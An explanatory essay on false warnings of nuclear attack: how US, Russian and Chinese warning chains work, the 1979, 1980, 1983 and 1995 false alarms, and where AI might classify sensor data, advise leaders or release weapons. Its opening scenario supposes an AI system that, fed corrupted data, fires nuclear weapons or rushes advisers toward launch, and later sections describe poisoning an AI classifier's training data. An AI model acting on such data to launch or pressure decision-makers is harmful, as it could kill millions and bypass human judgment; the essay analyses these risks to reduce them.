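# False warnings of nuclear attack and AI systems that could retaliate on them

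## How a warning becomes a decision to retaliate, and where AI enters

A false warning of nuclear attack is a report of incoming missiles that nobody has launched. It can come from any part of a country's early warning system, which includes the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect launches and report them to leaders. False warnings have reached commanders several times since the 1950s, and people have so far caught the mistake. Armed forces are now looking to use artificial intelligence to sort warning data and advise the people who read it. Even an AI system that acted as its own side intended could help start a nuclear war if it got the facts wrong.

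*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a crisis that could lead to a false warning of nuclear attack. Diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, and hackers are inside allied military networks. Nobody has launched anything, but US satellites detect heat that might come from missile crews preparing to fire, and a radar in Alaska records unusually strong reflections over the Arctic.

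In a version of this scenario with an AI system, a bad software update turns the ambiguous readings into the tracks of two hundred missiles, and the corrupted data reach both the satellite and radar displays. The AI system combines the two and puts the probability of a first strike at 99%. (A first strike is an opening nuclear attack, usually meant to destroy the other side's weapons or leadership before they can be used.) Its commanders have instructed it to protect the country and to make sure that no such attack goes unanswered. If they have also given it authority to fire, it fires. If they have not, it tells the president's advisers, who believe it, that warheads will land in eighteen minutes, that two kinds of sensor agree, and that the country's land-based missiles will be destroyed if they wait.

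The system's error comes from corrupted data, not from its goals. If only the data were corrected, the system would report no attack. Making it more devoted to its commanders while the data stayed corrupted would not improve the result and might make it worse, because the goal of defending the country gives the system a reason to hurry.

AI researchers would call the system *intent-aligned*, meaning that it is trying to do what its human principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) want. Paul Christiano gave "alignment" this narrow sense in a 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, and wrote explicitly that an aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction or lack knowledge that it needs. Intent alignment therefore doesn't guarantee true beliefs or good judgment.

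The line between a system's goals and its beliefs is a little blurry. Commanders presumably want their system to doubt a bad sensor, so a system that trusts one too readily could be described as not fully sharing their aims. But a system can try to check its sensors and do it badly, as a conscientious officer can. The distinction is worth keeping because the two problems need different repairs, and work on a system's goals will not fix a corrupted data feed.

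### The warning chain

The early warning system is one part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American version alone includes more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. This section describes the American system because the United States has published far more about its arrangements than any other nuclear power.

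US infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising rocket's exhaust, and Hays expects them to give the first indication of any ballistic missile attack. He says their reports alone might be enough to wake the president.

Ground radars detect a missile later, once it has risen above the horizon. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and northern England cover the short routes over the pole. Others in Massachusetts and California watch for missiles from submarines off the coasts, and one in North Dakota tracks missiles precisely over the Arctic. The US military wants both satellites and radar, which rely on different physics, to detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. This requirement is called dual phenomenology.

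Then people have to make sense of the signals. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, wrote a 111-page instruction on this work in 2011, and the government released a redacted copy in 2018. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, goes through it for the Nautilus Institute, a research group. (Hayes and Hays are different people.) The command splits the work into three tasks:

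- *Detection* means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, and from the satellites already known to be in orbit.
- *Discrimination* means working out, from the direction and location of the event, whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies.
- *Notification* means sending the result to command centres: who fired what, when, and towards where.

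Each of these tasks produces some mistaken reports. The command can raise or lower the rate, but according to its instruction, it can never reduce the potential for such reports to zero. The balance it chooses depends on what is at stake. For short-range missiles that threaten troops abroad, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, they require a report that is "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous".

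A team at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, correlates the reports and makes a recommendation. The NORAD commander then judges whether the event is real and what kind of attack it might be, and warns both governments. The same information goes to the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a British operations centre.

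Leaders and commanders confer over secure lines, and Hays describes a series of escalating conferences. In the first, participants assess the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they convene a missile attack conference to confirm the details and consider the response. A final conference oversees the sending of orders. A false alarm can end at the first conference, as one did in 1979.

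Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications gear, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre turn the decision into a short encrypted message, which the crews authenticate before they act. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but crews cannot recall land-based missiles or disable them in flight.

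Detection, assessment, conferences, the president's decision and the transmission of orders must all fit within the missiles' flight time. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some others, such as missiles from a submarine close to shore. The president has only the time that the other steps leave. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

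The shortage of time is also the best argument for using AI in this process. Hays points out that if software made the warning data clearer sooner, more people could confer for longer before anyone had to decide. He also reports a concern that automated aids at this stage would raise the risk of a miscalculation that human judgment might have caught.

### Why a state would fire before the warheads land

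A state that fears a first strike can preserve its ability to retaliate in two ways. It can own weapons that would survive the attack, such as missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. Or it can *launch on warning*, which means firing after it detects an attack but before the incoming warheads explode, so that its vulnerable weapons are not destroyed first. Missiles in silos make this option tempting because silos do not move and an enemy knows where they are.

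The two courses rely on different evidence. A government that waits will have nuclear explosions on its territory as evidence, and the United States keeps sensors in orbit, mostly aboard GPS satellites, to detect them. One that launches on warning has only its sensor reports and the judgment of the people reading them. A false alarm can therefore lead it to start a nuclear war even if every person and machine in the chain handles the data correctly. Forces that would survive an attack remove much of the pressure to launch on warning, since a president who can count on the submarines would lose some missiles by waiting but could still retaliate.

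Hays distinguishes three courses: launching once the warning is unambiguous, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before choosing a reply. He finds elements of all three in US planning, and US leaders deliberately do not say which they would take. The silo missiles stay on high alert, which keeps launch on warning possible but does not show that a president would choose it. Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, defended that posture in late 2025 in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He opposed any reduction in the missiles' alert level, calling them the most responsive part of the force, and he rejected a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

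Russia is more open on this point. Its published nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin revised in November 2024, lists receiving reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions in which it could use nuclear weapons. A warning therefore meets this condition only if the data are judged reliable. Saltini and colleagues describe both the Russian and American command networks as sprawling systems inherited from the Cold War that answer to a single decision-maker. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a retaliatory order after the leadership has died.

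China long relied on a small nuclear force that would retaliate after absorbing an attack, but it is now adding the ability to launch sooner. The US Defense Department assessed in December 2025 that China has large radars and infrared satellites that would let it counterattack before an enemy's first strike could detonate. Chinese strategists call this posture early warning counterstrike. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and the posture does not break that promise as long as the warning is true.

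In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom searched Chinese military and technical writing for signs of how China would guard against a false alarm. They found many engineering proposals for suppressing false signals but hardly any discussion of political or procedural checks, and they conclude that China probably has no firm rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. They also report that an official at a missile research institute was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. This evidence about a secret system is indirect, since such a rule could exist without anyone writing about it in a journal, and Richter and Tom themselves say that high confidence is hard to reach.

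### Where AI enters

In this chain, AI could classify sensor data, advise people, and release weapons. Public evidence about all three uses is thin, and most of it is American. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current US warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what the machines detect. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how far the nuclear powers have gone beyond that is "a well-kept secret".

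**Classifying sensor data.** The best-documented project is a filter for the US infrared satellites. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force press article, reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. Operators routinely throw out these stray tracks, and nearly all of them come nowhere near causing an alarm about nuclear attack. The project's engineers trained software to label each track real or false by comparing dozens of its features, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, the software removed 80% of the false ones and none of the real ones.

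The filter saves a lot of labour, but it still leaves around 240 false tracks for each real launch. An operator who assumed that a track was probably real because it had passed the filter would be badly wrong.

It is unclear whether the filter is running today. Its managers planned to have it in operation by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that it would reach the satellites' ground stations that year, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. In September 2025 the US Space Operations Command accepted new data-processing software for missile warning, with promised gains in speed and accuracy. This modernised the relevant part of the chain, but it isn't evidence that machine learning is used there.

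Chinese military researchers have published designs in which a model combines readings from several sensors into a single assessment of whether a target is a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom worry that officers under time pressure would trust the combined assessment and lose track of what each sensor contributed. As far as is publicly known, China has not fielded such a system.

AI could also help prevent the opening scenario. Agahi lists uses such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and monitoring the sensors for unusual readings that indicate a malfunction. Such monitoring might have caught the bad update if it didn't rely on the same corrupted data.

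The documents on using AI to advise people mostly describe plans. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with humans keeping authority. According to Vaddi, a system could report during a war that another weapon has already destroyed a target, or that a target matters little to the president's objective.

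The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, set out a more concrete plan in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and displays new data within five seconds of arrival, preferably two. It asks for confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would both help people catch errors. It also wants a direct feed into automated command systems, in addition to the display for human operators. The call does not mention nuclear retaliation, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents it as a missile defence project, where a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor. But nuclear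 and conventional forces share many sensors and networks, so a threat picture built for missile defence could also end up informing decisions about nuclear retaliation.

Saltini and colleagues thought in 2025 that the integration of AI advice into the nuclear chain was very probably under way. Part of their case is that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak support, because those partnerships concern research and the testing of models for nuclear risks, and the laboratories do not run the warning centres. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The only advance they name in nuclear command is in cybersecurity.

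Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Correll told Strategic Command's 2026 symposium the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised its nuclear forces and their command networks. It is unclear from the remark where in the chain the AI would go. In its 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, so officers are getting used to machine advice in conventional war, whether or not the nuclear systems use it.

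Agahi argues that software advising on warnings may be good at recognising a launch but poor at judging whether it is a threat, because that depends on politics and on what the other side could be trying to achieve. People in the warning chain have dismissed false alarms by reasoning about exactly these things.

**Releasing weapons.** The United States committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop, meaning that the machine cannot act until a person approves. In 2024 China joined it in a simpler statement about human control of nuclear use. Vaddi says that no US nuclear delivery system has the autonomy to act without such approval, and Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China maintains automated retaliation. There is no public evidence that any state has given a modern AI system authority to launch. The scenario in which the machine itself fires is therefore largely a thought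 experiment, useful because it reduces the problem to believing a warning and acting on it.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give a government a reason to want it. The pledges also cover less than people often suppose. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and joined Vaddi in the ChinaTalk interview, calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the American position as a ban on AI in nuclear command. He wants AI used throughout the system, including in early warning, with only the first decision to use a nuclear weapon reserved for the president. He expects that after that first use, leaders would delegate all sorts of decisions, and AI would probably make many of them. Vaddi can imagine an even looser arrangement about thirty years from now, in which a president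 approves a war plan once and autonomous weapons already in the region carry it out without separate approval for each strike.

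## How faulty data come to look like an attack

An AI system that advised a president and one that fired on its own would depend on the same warning data, which can mislead in several ways. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traced false warnings to natural phenomena that resemble a launch, real launches that people misinterpret, and breakdowns in computers and communications. Two causes missing from their list are test data that leak into the live system and data forged by an adversary.

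Most of these are sensor faults, in the broad sense of any failure in sensing, processing or transmission that makes the data misrepresent the world. Misread launches are an exception, because the sensors correctly detect a real rocket but people or software misidentify it.

Hart and Goldwater also counted how often false indications occurred. At the time, duty officers at the US command posts discussed odd detections in a *missile display conference*, one step below the series of conferences that Hays describes. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences of this kind and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. Between January 1979 and June 1980, only four events led to the next level, a *threat assessment conference*, which brought in senior commanders. The causes were a falling rocket body, a Soviet training launch, a batch of test data and a faulty chip.

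None of the four was a natural phenomenon. Two arose inside NORAD's computer system, although NORAD spokesmen thought its equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year. One likely reason for this pattern is that a computer fault can put any number of missiles on the screen, while sunlight can imitate only a few launches.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Natural phenomena have caused serious alarms. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. The best-known case began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a klaxon sounded in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. His centre validated warnings from new infrared satellites that watched the American missile fields. The system reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five.

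Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) conclude in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false warning. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so infrared light from the ground had to cross a lot of air to reach them. The designers counted on that air to absorb unwanted sunlight. That night the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, in a straight line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds over Malmstrom would have had little air above them to absorb the light, and at that angle they could have reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. Different clouds would have lit up in turn, which would explain why the launches appeared one after another.

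Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union apparently did the following year, when it began keeping another satellite in a different orbit so that the sun could not dazzle both at once. Programmers also rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be massive. He later said that the ground radars had shown nothing either. This could not have reassured him much at first. The satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so even in a real attack the radars would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes. Forden and colleagues do not say how long the alarm lasted.

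Petrov remembered officers of the General Staff calling him for information, which suggests that the satellite warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. The popular story that he kept the alarm from his superiors may therefore be wrong.

Accounts also differ on how close this came to a launch. Chatham House, the British research institute, says the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has given reasons to doubt that. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he said that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before retaliating. If Soviet leaders followed the same rule in 1983, they would not have fired even if Petrov had confirmed the warning. There were also several command centres between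 his bunker and anyone who could order a launch. The danger was probably smaller than the popular story implies, but outsiders don't know exactly how Soviet launch arrangements worked that year.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD used to send messages constantly to the other US command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip worth less than 50 cents apparently began replacing some of those zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the equipment that prepared messages for transmission, after the computers that analysed the sensor data. NORAD's own data therefore stayed correct, and its staff had no way to see what they were sending.

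*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. The main events were roughly as follows, in Washington time.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
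| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
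| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes |

At one point a display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and they differed from post to post. Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. The senators accepted that the duty officer had called the higher conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and sees no good reason for either conference. He thinks the operators were following checklists that had no step for dealing with a display they didn't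 trust.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, GAO, lists a threat assessment conference on that day too. This looks like a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the alarm did not reach that level.

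There is also some doubt about whether the chip caused the June alarms. Engineers who examined it concluded that it had, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. Podvig adds that stray 2s do not explain the 6 missiles shown on a Pentagon screen on 6 June, or the 9,000 that appeared briefly at another command post on 28 May, which staff had dismissed as a random failure.

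Hart and Goldwater said that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war. The aircraft were preparing to escape an attack, and a strike would have required many more decisions. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

The alarm may also have come within a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, recalled in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about some 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because of the hour and the 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen,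 though Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to 1979. If it was June, the false numbers were still being passed up towards the president after the command posts had stopped believing them.

### Test data on a live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported, misleadingly, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this version. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test on an off-line backup system, so the engineers presumably thought they had isolated the test. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

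SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD saw the apparent attack at the same moment because their screens were all showing the output of one computer system. This is a common-cause fault, in which one fault or event misleads several sensors or channels at once, so their agreement is weak evidence.

The command posts caught the mistake because they also had data that did not pass through NORAD. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, forwarded Brown's explanation to the president. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds. The infrared satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found nothing, although both systems were working and NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. According to Brown, the commanders conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation says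 that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to report confidence that no attack was under way.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives a similar account. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks, for a president who could check it, although he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

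Brown found the episode broadly reassuring, since people had overridden the computer's mistake. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that the same false alarm might have gone much worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. His point about missile tests is particularly strong, because the satellites and radars would then have detected real missiles.

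The test programme was a known weakness, and NORAD had asked for a separate computer to run tests on but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system, but this did not protect every other site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that in March 1980 operators were running simulations at a new radar station, not yet in service, when the system treated one simulated target as real. NORAD called a missile display conference in response.

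### A research rocket, January 1995

A real launch can look like an attack when the people watching don't know what the rocket is for. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. For a few minutes, the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

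On 25 January 1995 Russia faced the same problem with a rocket from Norway. American and Norwegian scientists had launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says that officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile, with a height and range close to those of the American Trident II, a submarine missile. (A Russian army newspaper credits a different station, at Pechora.)

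Russian planners thought an American attack might begin with a single missile exploding high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. One missile off the coast of Norway was consistent with such an attack, so Petrov's reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack would not have settled this case.

The scientists had told more than 30 countries, including Russia, about the launch, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews. By one Russian account, the notice gave the place but no exact time, because the launch depended on the weather. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian foreign ministry official, wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the alarm went up automatically as far as President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. The mistake became clear when tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia, toward the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.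 Sokov says this took minutes, but a Russian government newspaper reports that people who were present remember it taking about half an hour.

The accounts compared by Russia Matters differ widely on how dangerous the incident was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig gave it "3 out of 10". He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day. They had motives to do so, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power and the forces that ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by another service. Yeltsin said that he had used the briefcase. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms control expert, told the American television programme Frontline the same thing and took it as a sign that the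 system worked.

Ten years later, PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* pointed out that Russia had never officially disclosed the details. Much of the alarming version is based on Yeltsin's own statement, which shows at most that he consulted his commanders. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, went further and wrote that he believed Yeltsin's officers had probably advised him to launch. Sokov had heard that the alert never reached the missile crews.

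### Forged and corrupted data

All four of these alarms were accidents, but someone could try to cause a false alarm deliberately. A forger could alter the physical scene so that healthy sensors recorded something that resembled a launch, or could leave the sensors alone and change the data between them and the people reading the display. The chip had a similar effect in 1980 when it changed a few digits. If the system used machine learning, a forger could also use what researchers call data poisoning, corrupting the examples from which the software learned so that it later misclassified certain signals.

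A competent forger's data would be harder to detect than the faulty chip's errors were in 1980. Officers then noticed that the screens disagreed and that the numbers made no sense, and a forger would avoid both mistakes. The 1979 test data were already coherent because engineers had written them to be. Only the direct feeds from the satellites and radars showed that the 1979 warning was false, so a forger would need to corrupt those feeds too.

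It is less obvious who would want to forge a warning. A state that faked an attack by its own forces would invite retaliation. A third party might gain from a war between two others, but it would be taking an enormous risk. An attacker might also forge warnings to make a real attack look like another malfunction. Senators Hart and Goldwater worried about this in 1980. The command posts had handled the false data well, but the senators asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. Officers who expect sabotage may also mistake a breakdown for the start of an attack. NORAD was once prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as evidence of an attack.

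*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, considers how adversaries might use these methods against AI in nuclear command. It warns that attackers could tamper with the data the software depends on. It also warns that analysts and policymakers often see only the software's output, so they wouldn't know which data it had used or whether someone had manipulated them. Poisoned data could also leave leaders unable to decide, once they knew that any warning might be fake.

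The evidence that attackers could forge a warning is much weaker than the evidence for accidents. Wehsener and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that got into an Iranian nuclear plant with no connection to outside networks, to show that protected systems are vulnerable, and the 2020 SolarWinds hack to show the danger from insecure contractors. Both cases show that determined attackers can get into sensitive networks, but neither involved a forged missile warning. Wehsener and colleagues also describe most discussion of AI in nuclear command as abstract.

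### What an AI classifier would catch, inherit and add

An AI classifier would probably be most useful for screening out false alarms caused by natural phenomena. Sensors constantly record stray reflections and hot spots, so engineers have plenty of training examples, and the Space Force's filter removed most of the false tracks in its trial. But in 1983 a computer was already making the first assessment, and it failed on an alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that its designers had not foreseen. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so a machine-learning classifier would have had few examples to learn from, and perhaps none of that alignment. It would have been much less likely to catch that false alarm than a later one like it.

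In the case of the faulty chip, an AI's effect would have depended on where it was installed. At NORAD, it would have read the sensor data and correctly reported no attack, but the chip would then have corrupted its report during transmission. An AI at SAC that received only NORAD's messages would have seen the same false missiles as the duty officer. One that compared those messages with the direct sensor feeds could have spotted the conflict immediately, though this comparison doesn't require AI. After the alarms, NORAD added ordinary programs to check that each outgoing message matched its input, and a screen to show its staff what they were sending. It also stopped using the attack format for line checks. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with the sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

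Test data would be a harder problem. Nobody has recorded a real mass nuclear attack, so engineers must rely heavily on simulations to train software to recognise one. An exercise scenario like the one in 1979 could then be exactly what the software was trained to classify as an attack, and the software might classify it with more confidence than a real attack. Reliably labelling simulated data and running tests on separate machines would help.

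In the Norwegian case, software could have compared the rocket with a list of announced launches in well under a second if somebody had entered the launch notice. Otherwise, it would have had no more information than the radar crew, and the rocket resembled a Trident missile.

AI could also add faults that the older systems did not have. One is poisoned training data, and Richter and Tom fear another from the Chinese designs that merge data from several sensors into one assessment. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely because one screen contradicted another, and a merged display could hide such a contradiction.

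In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), Tegmark imagined leaders trusting a detailed map of incoming missiles without knowing how the computer had produced it. Podvig drew a similar lesson from June 1980, when operators gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though they could see from satellite and radar data that there was no attack. They could also telephone NORAD, where people knew what the sensors had detected. Podvig points out that if the display had come from an AI model, the call might not have settled anything, because the people at NORAD might not have known how the model had reached its assessment.

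## How sensor reports turn into a belief that an attack is under way

An alarm is only evidence of an attack, and a person or a program has to decide how far to believe it. That depends partly on the sensors and partly on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two:

*odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

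Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm without one. If an alarm is 100 times as likely during an attack as without one, it multiplies the odds of an attack by 100.

An alarm without an attack can arise in two ways. The equipment may be faulty, or it may be working properly and mistake something else for a missile:

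*chance of an alarm without an attack = (chance of a fault × chance that the fault looks like an attack) + (chance that the system is sound × chance that it mistakes something harmless for an attack)*

A faulty computer chip caused the false warning of June 1980, while in 1983 sensors mistook sunlit clouds for missiles. Better detection software mostly reduces the second kind of error. Even if the Space Force's filter removed every stray reflection, a broken computer later in the warning system could still put a false attack on the screen. That alarm would not be evidence of an attack, because it would have appeared whether or not missiles were coming.

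### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers because governments keep the real ones secret. It divides time into ten-minute windows. In peacetime, the chance that an attack begins in any one window is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 190 years. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 window out of 100,000, which is about once every two years.

If one sensor raises an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.00001, or 99,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 in 10 million by 99,000 gives odds of about 0.01, so the probability of an attack is about 1%. About 99 out of 100 alarms are false, even though the sensor is very good, because attacks are so rare.

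Suppose a second sensor also raises an alarm. If the two sensors make mistakes independently, the second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99,000 again, to about 980 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

Dual phenomenology is meant to justify that second multiplication. Most natural phenomena cause false detections in only one kind of sensor. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, can cause one in an infrared satellite but doesn't produce a missile's radar echo. The US military also prefers to have two infrared satellites view a launch from different angles, which Hayes says helps it locate and identify the missile. A second view would expose a reflection visible from only one direction, but it is weaker evidence than a radar detection because both satellites use the same kind of sensor.

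Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, estimated that the second kind of sensor would confirm an attack 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. The president would then have 17 to 21 minutes to decide if the missiles were land-based, but only about three minutes at best, and none at worst, if a submarine launched a missile with a 12-minute flight.

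A sensor's silence is also evidence against an attack if the sensor should have detected one by then. In the example, a sensor misses only 1% of attacks, so its silence cuts the odds about a hundredfold, and the probability of an attack falls from 1% to roughly 0.01%. But silence from a radar that could not yet have detected the missiles is not evidence either way, which was Petrov's difficulty in the first minutes of the 1983 alarm.

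### Faults that hit both sensors

The figure of 99.9% depends on the sensors failing independently. That is plausible for false alarms caused by natural phenomena, because the sensors rely on different physics. It is much less plausible for faults, because satellite and radar reports may pass through the same computers, software and communication lines before anyone compares them. Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, argued in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing, according to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018).

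Suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault in shared equipment and so appear on both sensors. Two separate mistakes would coincide in about 1 window in 11 billion, but the shared fault would produce a false double alarm in 1 window in 2 million, thousands of times as often. The likelihood ratio for two alarms falls from nearly 10 billion to about 2 million, and the probability of an attack given two alarms is only 16%. Nearly all of the other 84% is the probability that a shared fault caused both alarms.

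The second alarm is much weaker evidence because 1 in 20 false alarms on the first sensor would also set off the second. It multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20, compared with 99,000 for an independent sensor. Two peacetime alarms would make an attack more likely than not only if shared faults caused less than 1% of false alarms, and 99% likely only if they caused fewer than about 1 in 11,000.

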